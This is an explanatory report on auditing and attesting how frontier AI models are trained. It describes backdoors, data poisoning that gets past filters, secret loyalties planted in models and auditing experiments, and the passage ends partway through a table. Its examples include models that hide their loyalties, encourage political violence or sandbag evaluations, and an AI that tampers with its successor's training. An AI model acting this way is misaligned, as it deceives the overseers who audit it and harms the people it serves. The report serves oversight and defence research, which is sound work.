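# External audit and attestation of how frontier AI models are trained

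## What it means to audit a training process

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the state of the art. The company that trains such a model, its developer, runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well and scores well on set tasks. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from rules the developer wrote. Nobody can yet read the weights the way a programmer reads source code, so anyone who wants to know what a model learned, and who influenced it, depends heavily on the records of its training: the data, code, approvals and saved copies of the model.

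An auditor of the training process examines those records, and the systems and people behind them, to establish whether the developer trained the model as it claims and whether anybody gave the model a hidden purpose during training. The obvious precedent is financial auditing, in which an independent accountant checks a company's accounts and signs an opinion that investors rely on without seeing the ledgers. Users, insurers and governments have little comparable assurance about AI. Brundage and colleagues describe the building of frontier systems as largely opaque to these groups.

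### From raw text to a released model

Frontier developers publish little about their training, so the example here is a smaller model. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, released the data, code, logs and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes their training history.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, higher-quality collection with more mathematics, code and instructions, and a short further stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

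Post-training changes that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it receives pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout, the team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The timeline for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model was as follows.

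| Stage | What the model learned from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | two parallel runs over 100 billion tokens each | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers with the reasoning written out | about 2 days |
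| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | several days, on an unstable cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks with a scored outcome | about 5 days, at least one of them lost to instability |
| More reinforcement learning, after the first release | a continuation of the best earlier run | 21 days |

Even this carefully kept history is untidy. The pretraining figure includes restarts after crashes. The team scheduled 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. It merged midtraining runs, repeated each post-training stage with different settings to find the ones that worked, and kept training after the first release. This is all ordinary engineering, but it means that a developer cannot give an auditor one clean run to compare with one plan, and that an extra restart or merge would not look unusual.

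It is at least possible to keep and publish such a history in full. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss family of models, describes a separate public repository for each post-training stage, so that outsiders can follow the lineage checkpoint by checkpoint, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a release of similar completeness. Most developers stop well short of this. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what 41 model releases disclosed about pretraining. Of the 27 that made their weights public without qualifying as fully open, 23 stated how much data went in, and none supplied the training code or data that others could reproduce. (Publication has its own limit: a published dataset does not prove that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else.)

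### Backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) takes the term "integrity" from information security. A model has integrity, in this sense, if it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. An engineer who slips examples into the training data without permission makes an unauthorised modification. A change that a chief executive orders and then conceals may be fully authorised, so only the word "secret" covers it.

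A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears, such as a phrase, a random string or a feature of the surroundings. In one of Banerjee and Aarne's examples, a model writes subtle security flaws when context clues suggest that it is working on US government code.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a secret loyalty as a disposition to advance the interests of a specific person or group (the "principal") while the model appears to operate normally. A standard backdoor ties one fixed trigger to one fixed action, whereas a loyal model may act in many situations and in ways that nobody specified in advance. Lamerton and Roger place the two on a spectrum. The loyalties they built fall between the ends because they serve one politician under one fairly narrow set of conditions. Questioning the models mostly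 failed to expose these loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne's worst category is a model that schemes on the attacker's behalf across all kinds of situations, without needing a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to do this but might soon acquire them, though such judgements go out of date within months. They also note that attackers may use the same method to plant this scheming as to plant triggered behaviour, and that which one results depends mainly on how capable the model is. If so, an auditor of the training process can search for the planting itself without knowing which kind of hidden behaviour to expect.

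### Where somebody could get in

The easiest attack requires no access to the developer, because pretraining data come largely from the public internet, where anyone can post text. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned, so that users could get past the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. Attackers can't be sure of success, however, because developers filter their data and most planted text may never reach the model.

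The filter is therefore valuable to attackers. In a fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, intruders steal the credentials of pretraining engineers to study the filtering algorithms, then flood public repositories with text that passes them. The intruders never edit the developer's files, so an auditor who looked only for altered files would find none. Any trace would be in the record of who had read the filter. An insider with permission to edit the filter could get such text into the training data more simply, by letting one source through.

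Post-training data are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with them, but can then do so more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet these data less rigorously than data they take from the internet. Outsiders can also interfere when a developer trains on users' ratings, because a coordinated group can prompt the model for the answers it wants and rate them highly.

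Someone can change what a model learns by altering the code, without touching any training document. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and the scores determine which behaviours strengthen. Adding one condition that gives slightly higher scores to answers favouring a certain company could teach the model that preference, even if the tasks themselves look innocent. The training code determines which files the run loads, in what proportions, and from which checkpoint it resumes after a crash. A person who controls that code could add examples that aren't on the official data list.

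Finally, someone could tamper with the weights themselves. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude edits, since zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the model's error rate jump away from the curve in the logs. That reasoning holds for crude damage but is weaker for a careful edit that leaves ordinary performance unchanged. They are concerned about a similar attack, the model swap, in which somebody trains a poisoned version separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They propose signing each checkpoint and recording its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that the developer can trace the released model back through every stage.

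### Who would do it

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models as a security goal, so at least one frontier developer considers tampering a risk worth planning for. Opinions differ on who poses the greatest threat.

Banerjee and Aarne put foreign states first: they have money, skilled intruders and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. Employees come next, whether a foreign service has recruited them or they act from conviction or grievance. Junior engineers handle the data and weights every day and attract less notice than executives. Executives pose the risk that accountants call management override: they can often bypass security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews meant to catch them.

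Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises a longer report by the same research organisation, puts leaders within AI projects at the top of the list. Developers already use AI systems to write code and help with research. In the summary's main scenario, a chief executive directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them, and each generation passes that loyalty to its successor, without any employee knowing. Banerjee and Aarne add the case of an AI system that tampers with its successor's training for its own ends, without human instruction.

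Part of this disagreement is about timing, since Forethought has in mind a future in which AI has replaced much of a developer's staff, but the disagreement still makes a large difference to the audit. If the threat is a foreign intruder, management and the auditor want the same thing, so the auditor can treat what management says as evidence. If the suspect is the chief executive, the auditor has to check those statements against something management could not have altered.

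### Evaluation, audit and attestation

An audit is an independent examination of systems, records and practices against stated claims or standards. An evaluation tests what a model does or can do, though Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measuring organisations. If the concern is that a model has a hidden loyalty to a politician, an evaluator questions the model and studies its answers, while an auditor asks who approved the fine-tuning data and whether the hash of the released weights matches the last checkpoint in the log.

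An attestation is narrower than either, and more formal. The developer first makes a written claim, for instance that it trained a certain model from listed data with listed code, and that two people approved every change. An independent practitioner then gathers evidence and signs an opinion on whether the claim is fairly made. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts, distinguishes this from a direct engagement, in which the practitioner also does the measuring. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a direct opinion on whether the claim is fairly made. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light suggesting the claim is materially wrong.

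Attestation can cover more than finances. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors, lists systems, processes and behaviour among the things a practitioner may examine.

Three parties take part, and ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from the English institute of chartered accountants, sets out their roles. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for what is being examined and usually makes the claim about it. The practitioner does the examination. The users rely on the result, and for a frontier model they might be a government department, a bank that builds on the model, or an insurer. ICAEW's *The five elements* notes that there must be at least one user besides the responsible party, so a report that a developer commissions solely for its own use does not qualify. Either the developer or the users may hire the practitioner,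 but the practitioner may not take over the developer's role. Under the PCAOB standard, the responsible party must accept responsibility for its claim and must not base it solely on the practitioner's work.

Publishing the opinion to the whole world makes its users harder to identify. When users are unidentified, ICAEW advises the practitioner to accept the work only if a typical user can be identified, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the criteria suit the people who will rely on the opinion. "Investors" is a workable group, but "everyone whom the model might affect" is probably too broad.

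### Done as declared, declared well

An audit's conclusion depends on the yardstick it uses, which accountants call the criteria. In an attestation of training, the natural criteria are the declared process, the developer's own written account of how it trains a model. The practitioner compares what happened with that account. Under *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the opinion can address whether the responsible party's assertion is fairly stated in all material respects. An opinion in that form does not certify that the declared process was good or that the model is safe.

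Under the PCAOB standard, the client or the responsible party may write the criteria, and one of them selects which criteria apply. In the standard's example, one company measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, another measures it by repeat purchases within three months, and both criteria may be suitable. But criteria must be free from bias, measurable, relevant and complete enough to omit nothing that would change the conclusion, and a practitioner should refuse work on criteria too vague to give consistent results. "Two people approved every change to the fine-tuning data" would pass that test, while "We train our models responsibly" would not. A much weaker rule might also pass if it were equally precise.

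Suppose a developer's declared process allows any senior researcher to add fine-tuning examples alone, and one adds examples that teach the model to favour a foreign government. An auditor could truthfully report that the process ran as declared, even though the model has a secret loyalty. Poisoned public data can produce the same result without any wrongdoing inside the company. A developer could declare that it collects public code and passes it through a certain filter, do exactly that, and still train a model with a backdoor.

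Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both the truth of the developer's claims and the quality of its practices against outside standards. They acknowledge that judging quality requires a meaningful set of standards. Without one, an auditor can criticise a declared process but has no agreed basis for failing it. They also borrow the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the auditor's more limited mandate. Most people will similarly take a finding that a model was "trained as declared" to mean that the model is safe.

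The limited opinion is still useful because it gives customers and regulators a fixed text to criticise, and a developer that departs from that text has made a false claim. The IAASB definition of a misstatement covers deliberate falsehoods and omissions as well as honest errors. An executive who orders a secret loyalty trained into a model must therefore either disclose it in the declaration, where the auditor and perhaps others will read it, or omit it and sign a false declaration.

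## Why testing the finished model is not enough

An auditor could skip the declaration and the records and look for a hidden loyalty in the finished model. This would be far less intrusive than reading a company's training logs, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the test. How well it works depends partly on what the tester can see. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). Researchers have tested both kinds of access by planting hidden behaviour in models and checking whether a tester finds it.

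### Questioning a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger trained a loyalty to one politician into the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the trained models encourage the user to act, including by violence. All three did so in about 70% of fresh conversations that met this condition, compared with at most one in 40 when the condition was absent and at most one in 100 when the user favoured a different politician.

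The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with black-box methods, five of which were fixed scripts. In the simplest, the auditor asks the model whom it secretly serves. In two others, the auditor starts a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" in the model's answer or in a supposedly private scratchpad, and the model finishes it. Another script drops the chat format and has the model continue a text. The last has the model write the user's side of the conversation as well, so that it questions itself. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in longer conversations and scores the transcripts.

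They repeated the audits with different amounts of prior knowledge. The table shows the share of 150 attempts, across all five scripts, that exposed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The circumstances that set this loyalty off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
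| The politician, but not the circumstances | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Zero hits in 150 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, so an auditor who made thousands of attempts might eventually get one. But that hit would be mixed in with false alarms. An AI judge flagged 106 attempts across all the models in the study, and human reviewers upheld only 71.

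Petri did no better when the auditor was missing either fact, and its scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for the untouched originals. When the auditor had both facts, each loyal model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. But the untouched model with 1.5 billion weights gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because it was a weak model that went along with extreme requests. An auditor relying on these numbers alone would have wrongly picked it as the most likely to be loyal.

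Lamerton and Roger say an auditor can confirm a suspicion by swapping in other names and comparing the results. With both the beneficiary and the circumstances known, the five scripts exposed the 7-billion-weight model's loyalty to its own politician in 18% of attempts and produced apparent loyalty to four alternatives in 4% to 8%. Without a suspect, the auditor has to try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible set of circumstances. Two hundred beneficiaries, fifty sets of circumstances and twenty conversations for each pair would make 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call such a search prohibitive. That may be too pessimistic for a rich developer with automated auditors, but even then the search would fail if the list didn't include the right pair.

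Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary chat data at three concentrations and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each mixture. They asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, and gave no hint about politicians or loyalties. At a concentration of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were loyalty examples. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. In a forum version of the work, Lamerton and Roger describe the one loyalty example flagged at 3.125% as guidance for political violence and argue that a single such example should trigger a full investigation.

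These counts are tiny, and they measure how many of the monitor's alarms were correct, not how many loyalty examples it missed. The data were also blatant and fairly concentrated. If one document in a million were poisoned, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poisoned documents, so a monitor for a frontier training run would have to read nearly everything.

### What access to the weights adds

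Lamerton and Roger did not examine white-box methods. The best-known test of such methods is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from whatever graded it and to conceal this, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three succeeded. The teams used various auditing tools, and Lamerton and Roger say the game showed that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features a person can interpret, could recover hidden objectives. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

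*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which did not know how the models had been trained, spent 160 person-hours examining them. It classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

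The team's white-box tool was a set of linear probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in the activations. The probes correctly identified one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the team did not know how far to trust them. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models as well, and the score rose only to two out of five. The first team had directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform, so a list of the fine-tuning data would presumably have settled most cases quickly.

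Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the exercise many times. (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic in 2025, had already done this with the model from the Marks game.) They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All of them were black-box tools that used a second model to produce many varied prompts.

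White-box tools helped less. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because their noisy output sent the investigator after false leads. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

In one of the successful investigations, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. This tool worked by drawing out traces of the training data, and an auditor with access to that data could have read it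 directly.

Other results are more encouraging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that succeeded on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it, so these seven were relatively clear cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. However, nobody had trained those saboteurs to conceal anything, whereas a model with a secret loyalty would conceal it.

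### From small models to frontier models

All of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately corrupted. The largest of Lamerton and Roger's models has 32 billion weights, and the AuditBench and sandbagging results come mainly from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. But the main difficulty is probably not size but that nobody knows whether a real secret loyalty would resemble the planted ones. Some differences could make it easier to detect, and others could make it harder.

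Some researchers suggest that real cases would be harder to find than experimental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief, narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a disposition acquired over a long training run may be more diffuse. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model often failed to activate in conversations unlike its training data, and they think an attacker with more money and better data could fix that. But a loyalty that activates more widely might also give an auditor more chances to detect it.

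Other differences favour the tester. The AuditBench investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was never a frontier model, and a stronger investigator would probably use the same tools better. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident, because it never has to reason about the deception in text a monitor could read. That caveat matters less for secret loyalties, which somebody does train into the model deliberately.

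The results also depend heavily on the method of planting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an AI auditor to look for biases planted in clinical models. All three of the auditor's white-box tools helped it find a racial bias, but one of them made an age bias harder to find. The more openly a model talked about its bias, the more often black-box auditing succeeded (a correlation of 0.79). Detection rates from such experiments therefore can't be applied to a frontier model. A weaker claim does still apply, which is that a model can have a loyalty, act on it regularly in the right circumstances, and still pass a reasonable-looking set of tests. Lamerton and Roger give three examples of this, though one is enough to establish the claim.

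### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no practical tool can fix these failures, though better tools might eventually fix them in others. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, without the bank noticing.

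Honest training yields a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a different classifier, *h̃*, and a secret key. Given an input *x*, the company can use the key to compute a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite of its answer for *x*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

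A backdoor can be hidden from a black-box tester in any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This version of the backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent, so such training can't reliably remove it. The guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable does not cover a tester who can read the classifier's code or weights.

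The white-box result also covers a tester who can see the weights and all the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. It covers two simple methods that learn on top of randomly chosen features: Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer. The tester still cannot tell whether there is a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These are lattice problems for Random Fourier Features and a problem called planted clique for the networks. The attacker uses honest data and runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully, tampering only with the random numbers that go into it.

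Neither result shows that someone could hide a secret loyalty in a language model this way. Language models are much more complicated than the models in the white-box proof, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. Their backdoor also flips a yes-or-no answer on a specially prepared input, which is very different from a disposition to help a politician whenever there is an opportunity.

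For attackers who work through the training data, there is now a theorem pointing the other way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose only influence is through the labels on poisoned examples, which teach the model which inputs are triggers. Call the labelled sample *S*, and let *B* report whether the backdoor fires. Then

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

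is itself a program that recognises triggers, with the same error rates as the backdoor. Anyone with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and obtain an equally good recogniser. It follows that a trigger too complicated for a defender to learn is also too complicated for an attacker to teach. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, a learnable secret trigger became easier to plant and easier to reconstruct together, while for a cryptographically hard one both attacker and defender stayed at chance.

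The defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples of the trigger. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether one exists, and a tester who sees only the finished model may have no examples. If the developer kept the poisoned data, the archive contains examples, but someone still has to recognise them. The theorem also leaves out attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers, which is how existing cryptographic backdoors are planted. Reading the training data would not expose these backdoors either. An auditor would need a record of how each checkpoint was produced from the last, and some assurance about the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party doing the checking could supply the random numbers.

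### When the training data look innocent

The dataset monitor caught Lamerton and Roger's examples because they were visibly wrong, but poisoned data need not be. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait anyway. They also cite Phantom Transfer, a technique whose poisoned datasets got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was targeting. They know of no method that detects either. Lamerton and Roger accept that such data could defeat their monitor, which is one reason they still want better tests of the finished model.

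The size of the training data is a problem even when a filter can recognise poisoned text. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment came to about 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the same amount could backdoor a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and that a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would then need a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The assumption that the amount needed stays constant at frontier scale is untested, but a filter would have to be extraordinarily good to change the conclusion. A filter that strict would also discard a lot of harmless text and make the model worse.

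So an auditor who only read the training data could pass a disloyal model. But training records can also show where the data came from. Subliminal learning works only when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it derive from the same base model, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. With that log, an auditor can identify risky text by its origin, even if the text looks harmless. The auditor would then need to examine that text more closely, because the log can't prove that it carries a hidden trait.

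Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing both the data and the model, and testing the model at each checkpoint as well as at the end. The experiments suggest why auditing both should work better than auditing either alone. Black-box tests of the loyal models found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, which a single flagged training conversation could supply. Test results can also guide the data audit. Searching trillions of tokens for anything sinister is hopeless, but if tests suggest that a model favours a certain company, the auditor can search for text about that company and for the people who added it. If nothing in the declared data would explain the preference, it may be an accident of training, or the developer may have trained the model on something it did not declare.

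## Who has proposed outside checks, and what they ask for

An outsider can't both test a model and search its training data unless the developer allows it. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed terms for such access. They want developers to keep broadly similar records, but they disagree about who should read them and whether the checks should be voluntary.

### An auditor who can read the code

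Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote the April 2025 report behind Forethought's summary on AI-enabled coups. They recommend "alignment audits", which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. A model that seems to follow its rules could still fail, because somebody may have trained it to seem that way.

They want auditors to have comprehensive access to the model's internals and its training data. Ideally, auditors would also receive:

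- the code for the training algorithms
- the code that generated the training data
- the detailed commit history, which records each change to that code
- logs of other relevant activity, which could include work on researchers' own computers and the written reasoning of AI systems that helped to build the model

They argue that planting a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques, which an auditor would spot much more easily with access to all the code and data. They cite the Marks auditing game, in which a team with only black-box access failed to find the hidden objective and teams with the training data found it. That result supports the request for data but shows little about how much the code or the commit history would add. The logs of AI reasoning could matter most in Forethought's main scenario, where few employees are left to interview.

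Forethought prefers independent third parties as auditors, to minimise conflicts of interest. If a developer refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought's fallback is for an internal team to audit with greater access and the outsiders with less. This is a large concession, because an internal team works for the leaders Forethought worries about most. The outsiders could check the team's conclusions only as far as their own access allowed.

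As a partial remedy, a footnote in the report suggests letting outside auditors question an AI system that can read sensitive data but cannot leak it. The auditors would then have to trust that system. Forethought gives a reason for doubt when it discusses a different case, a single national AI project far ahead of everyone else. Such a project's audits of its own models would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might also have secret loyalties. Outsiders could not easily step in, because the project would know far more than they did about creating and detecting loyalties. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their best AI research systems with auditors, and advises governments against centralising AI development unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

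The report also recommends measures that would make a loyalty harder to plant. One team would write the rules for the model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would run the training. Several people would review all the code, and the developer would keep the finished model's hash in several safe places. A separate team would try to plant a loyalty to test these defences. The recommendations on alignment audits leave open practical questions such as how often an auditor should return and what should happen to a model that fails.

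### If a leader removes the safeguards

Forethought wants governments to make developers adopt these measures through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. It also wants both the executive and the legislature to build enough technical expertise to oversee developers. It considers government contracts with developers a particularly practical place to start.

Forethought gives several reasons to adopt audits and other safeguards against coups, while accepting that a determined leader could remove many of them first. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, nor can a chief executive dismiss government oversight. Ending transparency would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. Safeguards that barely slow research are also harder to scrap on the pretext of efficiency.

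Another reply is that many people who would take power if it were easy may never set out to create the opportunity. If so, an audit can prevent an attempt even though a determined leader could have removed the audit. Finally, nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in agreeing on protections now.

The argument from motive seems the strongest of these for audits, because it only requires the audit to be in place when the temptation arises. The argument from contracts is weaker than it looks, because a contract restrains a government or a developer only as long as the other party wants to enforce it. It would do little if a head of state and a chief executive were working together.

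### Red teams and voluntary standards

Banerjee and Aarne worry about the same hidden loyalties but want government to play a different role. They group defences into four kinds: securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, auditing the model, and "AI control", which limits the damage a compromised model can do after release. Under AI control, the people using a model treat it as untrustworthy even if it has passed every earlier check, so they monitor its outputs and reasoning, give it narrow tasks and run it in isolated environments.

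Much of the work on securing training systems would also produce evidence for an auditor. Developers would log every change to the training data, keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and require several people to authorise a release. They could plant known malicious samples to check that the data filters still catch them. Training itself is harder to verify because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights before and after every step, along with the data and random seeds, but expect storage to be a major bottleneck. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill 200 petabytes.

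They consider all four kinds of defence significantly underdeveloped and do not expect market incentives to fix this. They recommend the following to the US government:

- **Red-team exercises.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security firms would try to corrupt models on test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and two or three more would join in the second year.
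- **Voluntary security standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would write them for frontier developers.
- **An information-sharing centre.** Developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would warn each other about attacks, with legal protection so that sharing did not breach competition law.
- **Research programmes.** Three new programme managers at government research agencies would fund work on detecting compromised models, securing training systems and AI control.

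The NIST standards would have three levels, based on the attacker's resources. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, the middle one against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. The standards would also cover ways of proving to a user that a developer trained a model on a particular set of published behavioural rules. This is close to an attestation of training, but Banerjee and Aarne mention it only briefly and do not explain who would supply the proof.

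The proposal calls for "clear standards rather than mandatory auditing requirements", so that companies can match their protections to their own risks and government buyers have a benchmark to measure them against. The programme would start as voluntary, but by the third year red-team exercises could become mandatory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

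This caution seems reasonable, because if auditors cannot reliably find a hidden loyalty, forcing developers to hire them may mostly produce false reassurance. Exercises and research could improve the methods first. Banerjee and Aarne also have a precedent in Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on American infrastructure and military networks using only publicly available tools. The findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

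A red-team exercise measures whether an attack would succeed on the day of the test, but it can't establish whether somebody tampered with a model that is already in use. Voluntary standards also work best against foreign intruders, whom the developer wants to keep out anyway, and offer much less protection against an executive who decides which standards the company adopts.

### Better tools for whoever does the checking

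Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that researchers can make progress on detecting secret loyalties because each one has a specific beneficiary. A tester can look for signs that a model treats one person, company or country differently from comparable ones. Lamerton and Roger's name-swapping test works this way, although it needed a suspected beneficiary to start from.

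The paper proposes five directions for research. Researchers would build a wider range of disloyal models to practise on, measure how well existing defences work against them, and find out which methods of planting a loyalty are practical. They would also look for ways to detect or remove a loyalty after training, and to protect the monitoring systems from tampering.

Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests. An auditor who used the developer's monitoring model could therefore be relying on a tool that an attacker had corrupted along with the model being audited. Kwon and colleagues want governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems under test, and to buy AI from several vendors. They also want developers to apply strict access rules to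 executives and to test for particular beneficiaries in their internal safety audits. These steps are useful, but they would not give an outside auditor any right to see the records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a general system of private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, who would look at misuse, unintended behaviour and harmful social effects as well as tampering with training. They would examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. An audit of only the public product could correctly find it well controlled and protected, but miss an internal research model with wide permissions or training systems left exposed.

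Audits differ greatly in depth, so the proposal assigns each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not it favors the developer. The table shows what each level means for the history of a model's training. The paper gives the cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see of the training | What the auditor could still miss |
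|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The developer's own statements about how it trains models | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of the training logs, parts of the training data, and records of how the developer allocated its computing power | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud |
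| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of where they came from | Deception that involves compromised monitoring, collusion or compromised hardware |
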